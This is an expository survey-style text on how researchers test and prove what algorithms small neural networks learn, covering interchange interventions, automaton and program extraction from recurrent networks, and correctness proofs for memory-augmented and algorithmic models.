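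$$y_t = W_h h_t + W_\mu \mu_t + b$$

The direct route from the controller allows a network to answer without its memory. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, found that this sometimes happened when they trained the network on bAbI tasks from different random starting points. Some runs learned to answer questions about new stories, while others only fitted the training examples. They compared answers computed from the memory term alone with answers computed from both terms. In the unsuccessful runs, the memory had almost no influence on finding the correct answer.

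They suspected that the direct route becomes useful early in training, when memory reads are still mostly noise. Training would then favour the controller, and the network might never learn to use the memory. Hao and colleagues' stack networks had similarly tended to rely on the controller's hidden state.

To counter this, Franke and colleagues introduced Bypass Dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of $h_t$ to zero on the direct route during training. They also tried normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range. The table gives the mean error over all 20 bAbI tasks, from five runs of each version:

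| Version | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Content lookup only | 17.6% |
| With normalisation | 13.6% |
| With Bypass Dropout | 9.7% |
| With both | 6.3% |

The improvement from Bypass Dropout supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. Dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting, and the unsuccessful runs had overfitted, so some of the gain may be unrelated to memory. Applying the same dropout to the memory route instead would be a useful control.

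Their measure of influence could also miss some use of the memory. The controller receives what the network read at the previous step, so information from memory can reach the answer through $h_t$. Erasing the memory just before the question would block both routes.

All four versions lack the link matrix, which records the order of writes. Franke and colleagues removed it because their trained networks hardly used it to answer questions. The mean error was then 17.6%, close to the 16.7% that Graves and colleagues had reported for the full design. This shows that a network can do about as well on these tasks without the matrix. But the comparison is between separately trained networks, so those trained with the matrix may still have used it.

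A network can also use its memory without learning the intended rule. Even with both changes, the network got 52% of the basic induction questions wrong. Franke and colleagues pointed to the shortcut of answering with a colour that appears more than once in the story. This gives the right answer in 3,449 of the 9,000 training stories, leaves a choice between two colours in 1,370, and leaves the network to guess among four in the other 4,181. The shortcut would be right about 58% of the time, which makes it hard for the network to learn a better procedure. When they started training a later version on stories in which all the colours and animals were different, its error on this task fell from 52.6% to zero.

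### Swapping two memory slots

Interventions can also distinguish between procedures that both depend on memory. Suppose a copying network has just read 101, 001 and the delimiter, and a researcher wants to know which of three procedures it uses:

- **Copy by position.** The network reads slot 1 and then slot 2.
- **Recall by content.** The network has stored a tag beside each vector, and looks up tag 1 and then tag 2.
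- **Controller only.** The network keeps both vectors in its hidden state and ignores the memory.

All three give the correct output. The researcher pauses the network before it answers and either swaps the entire contents of the two slots or erases slot 1.

| Change to memory | Copy by position | Recall by content | Controller only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101, 001 | 101, 001 | 101, 001 |
| Swap the slots | 001, 101 | 101, 001 | 101, 001 |
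| Erase slot 1 | error, 001 | error, 001 | 101, 001 |

Swapping the contents of memory slots reverses the output only if the network copies by position. If it recalls by content, each tag moves with its vector, so the network still retrieves the vectors in the right order. A network that ignores its memory would also be unaffected by the swap. Erasing a slot distinguishes these last two cases, because it should disrupt recall by content but have no effect on a network that ignores its memory.

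An erased slot may be unlike anything the network met in training, and it could disrupt the controller for reasons unrelated to the missing vector. Replacing the slot's contents with something the network wrote itself is often safer. For example, the researcher could run the network on 110, 011 and copy slot 1 from that run into the original run. However, this swap would not distinguish copy by position from recall by content. Both predict the output 110, 001, because the new slot 1 would contain 110 and, if the network uses tags, tag 1.

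Copying slot 2 of the second run into slot 1 of the original is a better test. If the network copies by position, it should output 011, 001. If it recalls by content, memory would contain no tag 1 and two copies of tag 2, so the first vector should be wrong and the second should be a blend of 011 and 001. Interventions, like test inputs, have to be chosen so that the hypotheses predict different results.

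### Testing a whole algorithm

Geiger and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general method, based on a theory called causal abstraction. It has four steps:

1. State the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network.
3. Run the network on one input, but replace the value of one part with its value from a run on another input. This is an interchange intervention.
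4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

The two-step algorithm for adding three numbers computes $a = x + y$ and then $a + z$. An interchange intervention tests whether a network does the same by replacing the part of its state thought to hold $a$ with the same part from a run on another input. If $z = 3$ and a run on 4, 5, 6 is used to change $a$ from 3 to 9, a network that answers 12 passes one test. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs, which a computer could check exhaustively. If every replacement gave the predicted answer, both for $a$ and for the part that holds $z$, this would prove that the network holds the sum of the first two numbers in one part and uses it to compute the answer. It would not show how the network computes $x + y$.

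Networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report the share of replacements that give the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this share, the interchange intervention accuracy, as a measure of approximate fit. A high share can be misleading if many of the replacements should leave the answer unchanged, because a network that doesn't use the part in question would also pass those tests.

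Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their algorithm determines how each phrase in one sentence relates to its counterpart in the other, then combines the results. They compared an LSTM with BERT, a transformer already trained on ordinary text. The LSTM scored 46.3% on new examples and BERT scored 88.5%.

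The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried replacements between all of them. For almost every kind of phrase, they found a sizeable subset of examples on which BERT matched the algorithm under every replacement. The subsets for the LSTM were much smaller. Probes had suggested that BERT stored the relation between the two object phrases almost everywhere the researchers looked, but interventions showed that it used this information in only a few places.

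This is good evidence that BERT used some of the intermediate results in the algorithm. But the researchers chose each subset after seeing the results, and they gave no rule for telling whether a new example would belong to it. BERT had received the correct relations between phrases as extra training examples, and without them it scored only 54.5%. So the experiment shows that a network can learn to use these intermediate steps when its training includes them, but not whether it would find them from the final answers alone.

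### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared networks that give the same answers by different procedures. The task was addition modulo 59, in which numbers wrap round after 58 as hours do after 12. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so a tester could settle the functional claim by checking every one.

Earlier researchers had found a network that solves this task by placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the two angles. Zhong and colleagues called this procedure Clock. They found that other networks instead average the two points and use the direction of the midpoint, which they called Pizza.

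On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all lie on the line that joins 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock, and each pair adds up to 4 on the clock. The procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

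The weakness is visible in the scores that the two procedures give to a possible answer $c$, where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers round the circle:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

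Zhong and colleagues trained two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed, equal attention weights, and both answered every question correctly. They then removed all but one circle from each network's representation of the numbers. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero for particular differences between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference. When they kept three circles, accuracy was 91.4% with fixed attention and 100% with ordinary attention.

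In a further check with a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. This evidence makes the two procedures hard to confuse, although the networks' answers would be identical.

Most of the networks in the wider study may have used neither procedure. By the researchers' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, represented numbers on circles. Some of these seemed to combine the two procedures. Anyone who analysed one network and assumed that the others worked the same way would often have been wrong.

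### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Networks that agree on ordinary tests may also fail differently on longer inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to follow a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and report the order after each one. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and used 90% of them for training.

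A network could apply the rearrangements one at a time, or it could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as in Liu and colleagues' construction for automata. To find out which, Li and colleagues took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the network on one sequence but, at one layer, replaced its internal states up to some position with those from the other run. If the final answer changed to match the other sequence, the effect of the first rearrangement had not yet moved past the replaced states.

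For eight rearrangements, the idealised procedures predict that the stretch must reach at least these positions:

| Layers completed | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

The results were consistent with the networks combining rearrangements in pairs, with the required stretch growing roughly exponentially from layer to layer. But only some networks appeared to rely entirely on this method. The others first computed the parity of the whole sequence (whether it amounted to an even or odd number of two-object swaps), which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined rearrangements to choose among the rest. In these networks, overwriting a middle stretch produced part of the right answer but the wrong parity.

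Both methods appeared even among runs that differed only in the order of the training examples. The network's design and starting point also mattered. GPT-2 networks learned each method about equally often, while Pythia networks usually learned the parity method when trained from scratch and the other method when pretrained on text. First training a network to predict parity made it more likely to learn the parity method.

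Both kinds of network were accurate up to about the training length, then got worse abruptly. Those without the parity step generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Those with it began to report the wrong order while still getting its parity right. Knowing the procedure therefore helped to predict how a network would fail, but even the networks with the better procedure did not satisfy the functional claim for all sequence lengths.

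Li and colleagues cautioned that these patterns don't prove a network uses one of the procedures, although any network that does use one must show them.

### How the choice of match can decide the result

The result of an interchange intervention depends on which part of the network the researcher chooses to stand for each variable. In the copying example, a network that recalls by content fails the test for copying by position when the researcher swaps the two physical slots. If the researcher instead defines "the contents of slot 1" as the vector with tag 1, wherever it is stored, swapping the vectors leaves the tags in place. The output then becomes 001, 101, as copying by position predicts, so the same network passes the test.

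Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to a network that also solves it, so that the network passes every interchange intervention. The proof assumes that the network loses no information about its input, can produce every possible answer from some state at each layer, and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated match can recover the whole input from the network's state, carry out the algorithm itself, and then pick a state that makes the network give the required answer.

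Such a match may exist without being easy to find, and the theorem does not guarantee that a match found on some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested the idea on language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a coin to", where the answer is "Ann". When they trained a flexible match on some examples and tested it on others, it scored 100%, even for untrained language models with random parameters. These models could not do the task, so a high score from a flexible match, like one from a large probe, does not show how a model does it.

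The usual reply is to require a linear match, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions in the network's state. The theorem does not apply under this restriction. In a model with 410 million parameters, the linear match score rose with the model's accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end. The linear test could therefore distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

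A search restricted to linear matches can miss variables that the network stores in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a match should be. A practical control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, since a high score for the trained network is weak evidence if the untrained copy scores equally high.

Memory-augmented networks have an advantage here because their memory already has numbered slots. A researcher can decide before the experiment that "the first vector" means the contents of slot 1, and then treat a failed prediction as a failure of the hypothesis. This works less well when the network spreads a write over several slots, and it doesn't help with the controller's hidden state.

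Another option is to choose an algorithm first and train the network to match it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to do this, in which the network's parts are trained to respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts. The resulting network could be easier to check, but this wouldn't show what a network learns in ordinary training.

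Méloux and colleagues (2025) raised the related problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can match the same network. Sometimes this is harmless because the algorithms describe the same procedure in different amounts of detail. In another of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, the network receives two pairs of items and must output true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Another checks only the first pair separately and does the rest in one step. A network that follows the more detailed algorithm also fits the simpler one, so there is no need to choose between them.

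The problem is more serious when the algorithms describe incompatible procedures. Researchers can then look for an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different results. The swap, for example, distinguishes copying by position from recall by content. If researchers find no such intervention, they have no grounds for preferring one algorithm and should limit their mechanistic claim to what the two have in common.

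### Complete accounts of large models

The clearest results come from small tasks with few plausible algorithms. Two leading groups that study much larger language models have moved away from trying to explain them completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

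Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a shift towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift was partly due to urgency, since newer language models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team therefore did not change priorities solely because of doubts that a complete account is possible. The change is also little evidence about whether Neural Turing Machines can be fully understood, since they are far smaller than these language models.

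## Evidence from extracted programs and proofs

An intervention tests a proposed algorithm only on the states and inputs that the researcher tries. A proof can cover every input, but most trained networks are too complicated to reason about directly. Some researchers therefore extract a small automaton or program from the network and prove that the extracted version is correct. Others design or train the network so that they can prove properties of the network itself.

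A proof about an extracted program does not automatically apply to the network. For example, the network that stores parity as +1 or −1 loses 1% of the stored value at each step. On strings of up to 50 symbols, the value never falls below 0.6 in magnitude, so the recorded values form two separate groups. A researcher who treats each group as a state will extract the two-state parity machine, which is correct on strings of every length. But the network becomes unreliable after 458 symbols, so the functional claim is true only of the extracted machine.

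### Grouping the hidden states

In the early 1990s, several groups extracted automata from recurrent networks. They ran a trained network on many strings, recorded its hidden states and clustered nearby ones into regions. Each region became a state of the automaton, and the recorded steps between regions became its transitions.

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) raised two objections. The first is that hidden states that are close together may lead to different outputs later, in which case they cannot be treated as a single state of an automaton. One of his examples is a system that holds a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A if the result is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher. Starting from 0.200 and 0.201, the outputs agree for six steps. On the seventh, the values are 0.600 and 0.728, so the outputs are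 B and C. Grouping the states into smaller regions delays this divergence but does not prevent it.

Kolen also described a network with three hidden values that behaves this way. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, and by the seventh step some runs gave a different output from the others. An automaton extracted from such a network would appear to choose its next state at random.

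His other objection was that the observer's choice of regions can determine what kind of machine the system appears to be. Suppose someone watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The notes contain runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of nearly the same length. Recognising the sequences produced by wheels of all speeds takes a stack. If the observer instead divides the view of the same wheels into left, centre and right, the notes contain three runs of nearly equal length, and a stack is no longer enough.

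Kolen accepted that these problems may not matter to an engineer who wants the automaton and will discard the network. They do matter for a claim about the network, but how much they matter depends on how the network behaves. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) observed in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that networks can become true finite automata if trained for long enough, because their states are drawn towards stable points. Das and Mozer built the clustering into the network, so that it learned to replace each noisy state with one of a finite set. This makes the division into states part of the network rather than the observer's choice.

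### Extraction by questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided fixing the regions in advance. They used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton by asking whether the network accepts particular strings and whether a proposed automaton always agrees with the network. Researchers can answer the first question by running the network. Nobody can answer the second exactly, so Weiss and colleagues compared the proposed automaton with a rougher one made by dividing up the hidden states.

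Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never have two 1s in a row. L\* first asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L\* proposes an automaton that accepts everything. To prevent the procedure from stopping there, the researcher has supplied one accepted and one rejected string at the start. If the rejected string is 11, it disproves the proposal. It also suggests a useful question, which is what happens when another 1 follows:

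| String | Accepted? | Accepted with a 1 added? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | No | No |
| 110 | No | No |
| 111 | No | No |

The answers form three patterns, so L\* proposes an automaton with three states. The states represent strings that can be followed by a 1 without producing 11, strings that end in a single 1, and strings that already contain 11.

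The procedure then checks this proposal against the hidden states, which at first all belong to one region. The empty string and 1 lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton, so either the region is too large or the proposal is wrong. To find out which, the procedure appends to both strings a continuation that separates the two states, here 1, and runs the network on the results, 1 and 11. The network accepts 1 and rejects 11, as the proposal predicts, so the procedure divides the region and restarts the comparison. If the network had contradicted the proposal on either string, L\* would have used that string to revise the proposal. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

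Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in the network's answers, which partly answers Kolen's objection about the observer. But Weiss and colleagues noted that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either is equivalent to the network. Both could miss the same rare behaviour.

The counterexamples are more secure because the researchers run the network on each one. In one experiment, an LSTM learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The extraction procedure soon found that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. The extraction itself failed, since the last complete automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The counterexamples still refuted the functional claim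 that the test score had seemed to support.

For networks trained on small random languages, the researchers limited each extraction to 30 seconds, and most finished sooner. Three runs on networks with 500 hidden values per layer reached the limit, but the last automata from these runs had only ten states and agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of random test strings on average. In 36 of 54 experiments, the method recovered exactly the intended language. An older method that split each hidden dimension in two did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks.

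However, no finite automaton can recognise brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Weiss and colleagues found that each automaton L\* produced for a network trained on brackets was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample let L\* add one more level. At about eight levels, the procedure found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. If a network with a stack had learned the full rule, the extraction would never end. For memory-augmented networks, it makes more sense to extract an automaton for the controller and treat the memory separately.

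### From hidden states to Python

An automaton with hundreds of states may be correct but hard to understand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead tried to turn recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method searches for the smallest network that learns a task, simplifies its parameters, and looks for clusters or a regular grid among its hidden states. It labels the hidden states with bits or whole numbers, then searches for formulas that describe how these labels change.

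For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which the method labelled with two bits, the latest output $a$ and the carry $b$. If the next two input bits are $c$ and $d$, the program it found is

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = 1 \text{ if } b+c+d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the ordinary method of adding and carrying.

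The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, using networks with at most 81 hidden values. Michaud and colleagues had included only tasks that a network learned with 100% test accuracy, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. They include addition in bases 3 to 7 and checking balanced brackets. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of transitions, and sometimes the network used continuous quantities that did not correspond to bits or whole numbers. The search for labels also grows quickly, from 40,320 possible labellings with three bits (eight clusters) to about 21 trillion with four.

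Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language with computer-checked proofs, to show that the extracted adder works for binary numbers of any length. The proof applies only to the Python program. The program handled ten-bit inputs, so there are only about a million possible pairs. Running the network on all of them would show whether it agrees with the program at that length, but not what it does with longer numbers.

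### Correctness by recursion

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) proved a result about a trained network. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a memory-augmented network in which an LSTM controller calls subprograms, moves pointers and writes to a scratch pad. Its reads and writes are exact because ordinary code carries them out. The network learns from execution traces, which list every call that the intended program makes.

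For addition, the scratch pad has rows for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that the program ADD handles one column, moves the pointers left and then calls itself. Each call resets the controller's hidden state to zero. For 38 + 47, the calls are:

| Call | Digits | Carry in | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 7 | 0 | Write 5, carry 1, move left, call ADD |
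| 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 | Write 8, move left, call ADD |
| 3 | End markers | 0 | Stop |

One call involves only the current column and the one to its left, so the number of different situations is finite. Each column can hold 100 pairs of digits, and the current column may or may not have a carry coming in, which makes 20,000 situations. If there is no column to the left, there are 100 more situations without a carry and 81 with one, because with a carry the current digits are the first digits of longer numbers and neither can be zero. The total is 20,181, which is the number of sums in the researchers' test set. The trained network produced the correct trace for all of them.

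Correctness for longer sums follows by induction. The first call starts with the correct carry, which is zero. Any call that starts with the correct carry writes the correct digit and leaves the correct carry for the next one. The next call starts with a blank hidden state, so the model behaves as it did in the tests, however many columns came before. Long carries, on which the Neural GPU had failed, therefore need no separate test.

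The version trained without recursion also added numbers of up to 5,000 digits correctly, so outputs alone hardly distinguished it from the recursive version. But its hidden state persisted through the whole sum, and each extra column could put it in a state that no test had covered. The difference did affect the answers on quicksort, where the network without recursion sorted every test array of seven items, 73% of those with 11 and none with 70, while the recursive version sorted them all.

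The proof assumes that the list of situations, which the researchers compiled by hand, is complete. It assumes that the scratch pad, pointers and call mechanism work perfectly, and that the controller always responds the same way to the same situation. It also assumes that the two numbers have equal length and no leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues said that a longer list of situations could remove this restriction.

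Keeping the list short limited the network's input. For bubble sort, the researchers had to give it only which of two numbers was larger, instead of the numbers. They also abandoned an earlier version of quicksort that did just as well in tests, because they could not work out all its cases.

Within these limits, the proof establishes both the functional claim and a mechanistic claim, since the network makes the same calls as the intended program. But the network learned those calls from traces, so the proof does not show that a network would find the procedure if trained only on sums and their answers.

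### Preventing drift

Resetting the hidden state prevents small errors from building up, and so does allowing only a finite set of internal states. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) does the latter for graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths. After every step, the network assigns each node and edge one of a few fixed states. It stores quantities such as distances separately, and these quantities affect the states only by helping to choose which neighbour a node receives a message from. Each node receives exactly one message, so the researchers could check every possible change of state.

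This gave them a guarantee that covers graphs of any size and applies to the trained network itself. But training required the correct states at every step. Without them, even breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers from a starting node, was too hard to learn perfectly. The best networks mostly used their states to number the layers, so they failed on nodes farther away than they had numbers for. A test on small graphs could miss this shortcut.

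The memory can also correct its own errors. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, designed a stack that blends neighbouring entries, like that of Joulin and Mikolov, and then applies

$$h(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-H(v-1/2)}}$$

to each blended value $v$. This moves values above one half towards 1 and values below it towards 0, and a larger $H$ makes the correction stronger.

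Suppose every entry is within 0.01 of its ideal value of 0 or 1, and one step of blending can increase the error at most tenfold. The blended values are then within 0.1 of the ideal. With $H = 12$, the function turns 0.9 into 0.992 and 0.1 into 0.008, so every entry is again within 0.01. The same argument applies to the next step, and so to any number of steps. Stogin and colleagues proved this for a network that imitates any pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. They said the method extends easily to Turing machines but did not give that proof.

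The proof uses parameters set by hand, so the theorem shows that a network with soft, trainable memory can work for unlimited steps, provided the stack has room, but not that training produces such a network. Since the proof also allows parameters that are close to the ideal, a researcher could in principle train a network of this kind and check whether its parameters are close enough.

### Choosing the shortest description

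Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, made their networks easier to analyse by rewarding simplicity. Their training score adds the complexity of the network to its errors on the data, both measured by description length. A rule that covers all the data is worth including if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the rule's own description. For example, if true parity and the version with a 20-symbol lock fit the data equally well, true parity scores better because its table is 256 bits shorter.

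The resulting networks learned to add and to recognise several counting languages, such as strings of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s and then equally many *c*s. The networks were small enough for Lan and colleagues to understand them and prove that they are perfectly accurate on any input. The proofs apply directly to the trained networks, so no program had to be extracted.

Such networks are hard to find. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* notes that the search failed on two kinds of bracket. It also reports that LSTMs trained on equal runs of *a*s and *b*s, using the usual penalties on large parameters, missed the correct solution even though they could represent it. Only the description-length score was lowest at the correct solution, so a general preference for small parameters cannot replace a preference for short programs.

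### Proofs that use an explanation

Most networks make some errors, but a researcher might still prove a lower bound on their accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 one-layer transformers trained with different seeds to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every one.

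They found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. With the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the 63 therefore gets only about 53% of the attention, so small effects elsewhere in the network could matter. The proofs use the explanation to avoid checking each input separately and assume the worst about everything it leaves out:

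| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Combine inputs that share key numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs takes about 67 million times fewer operations than checking every input, but its guarantee is much weaker. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for judging whether an explanation is both accurate and simple.

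These results prove a distributional claim about the network itself. If only the accuracy matters, 10,000 random tests would usually estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points, with much less computation than checking every input. The proof is more useful for testing the explanation of the network, because an explanation that leaves out something important gives a weaker guarantee.

The method may be hard to extend to networks that run for many steps. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, even though the actual errors were small. In a Neural Turing Machine, such errors could also accumulate with every read and write.

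### A universal machine in 2026

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its controller moves around an unlimited grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time. It learns from traces that show what an expert program read, wrote and did next, but not the program's internal states. These traces provide less information than Cai and colleagues gave their network, but far more than questions and answers alone.

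After training on 25 traces of binary sums with at most three digits per number, some controllers passed every test up to 5,000 digits. The tests included structured inputs such as two numbers made entirely of 1s. Adding two such numbers with 5,000 digits each takes 50,070,010 correct actions in a row. Another controller, with 4,335 parameters, learned to simulate Turing machines from written descriptions, including five machines that were not in its training data.

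Papazov and colleagues also built a faulty adder that matches every possible training trace up to three digits but stops too early on longer sums. It needs 14 states, compared with 11 for a correct adder. In five of the six settings with enough states for the faulty adder, models still learned to add 5,000-digit numbers. This is some evidence that gradient descent can favour general procedures when the data do not require them, at least for this design and starting point.

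The researchers extracted finite controllers by grouping nearby hidden states, using smaller groups whenever the transitions contradicted each other. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote eight proofs, which the researchers checked, showing that the extracted controllers add, multiply or simulate Turing machines correctly on inputs of any length.

To apply these proofs to the networks, Papazov and colleagues had to assume that no future run would break the grouping, though Kolen had raised the possibility that one could. In one version of the network, the hidden state is a set of probabilities, and a little probability leaks to the wrong states at each step. A leak of one in ten million could in the worst case outweigh the correct state after about ten million steps, and the longest sums take more steps than that. More training reduced the leak to the smallest positive number the computer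 could store. That makes failure very unlikely in practice, but the guarantee for unlimited steps still depends on the assumption.

They also proved that longer tests cannot solve the problem in general. For finite automata with a known number of states, some finite set of tests is always enough. For controllers with unlimited memory, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length, even from complete descriptions of both controllers. For example, a controller might run some other program for as many steps as its input is long, and make an error only if that program stops within those steps. An algorithm that could calculate a sufficient test length could also determine whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. A researcher can still prove that a particular controller is correct, as in these eight proofs.

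The methods differ in what they require and in what their results are about:

| Study | Result applies to | Network | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Extracted automaton | Up to 500 hidden values per layer | Behaviour that a small automaton can describe |
| Michaud and colleagues | Extracted program | Up to 81 hidden values | Hidden states that form bits or whole numbers |
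| Cai and colleagues | Trained network | Two-layer LSTM | Recursive traces and a complete list of cases |
| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | Trained network | One layer, used repeatedly | Correct states at every training step |
| Stogin and colleagues | Hand-built network | Sized to fit the automaton | Known rules |
| Lan and colleagues | Trained network | Small by design | A successful search |
| Gross and colleagues | Trained network | One layer, 8,320 parameters | An accurate explanation |
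| Papazov and colleagues | Extracted controller | 4,335 parameters for the universal machine | Traces of an expert's actions |

None of these proofs covers a network that learned to use a separate memory when trained only on inputs and answers, as the original Neural Turing Machine was. Its soft reads and writes make training possible but introduce small errors that a proof has to control. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest adding a discrete form of the Neural Turing Machine to their design so that it could handle more algorithms while still having few enough possible states to check.
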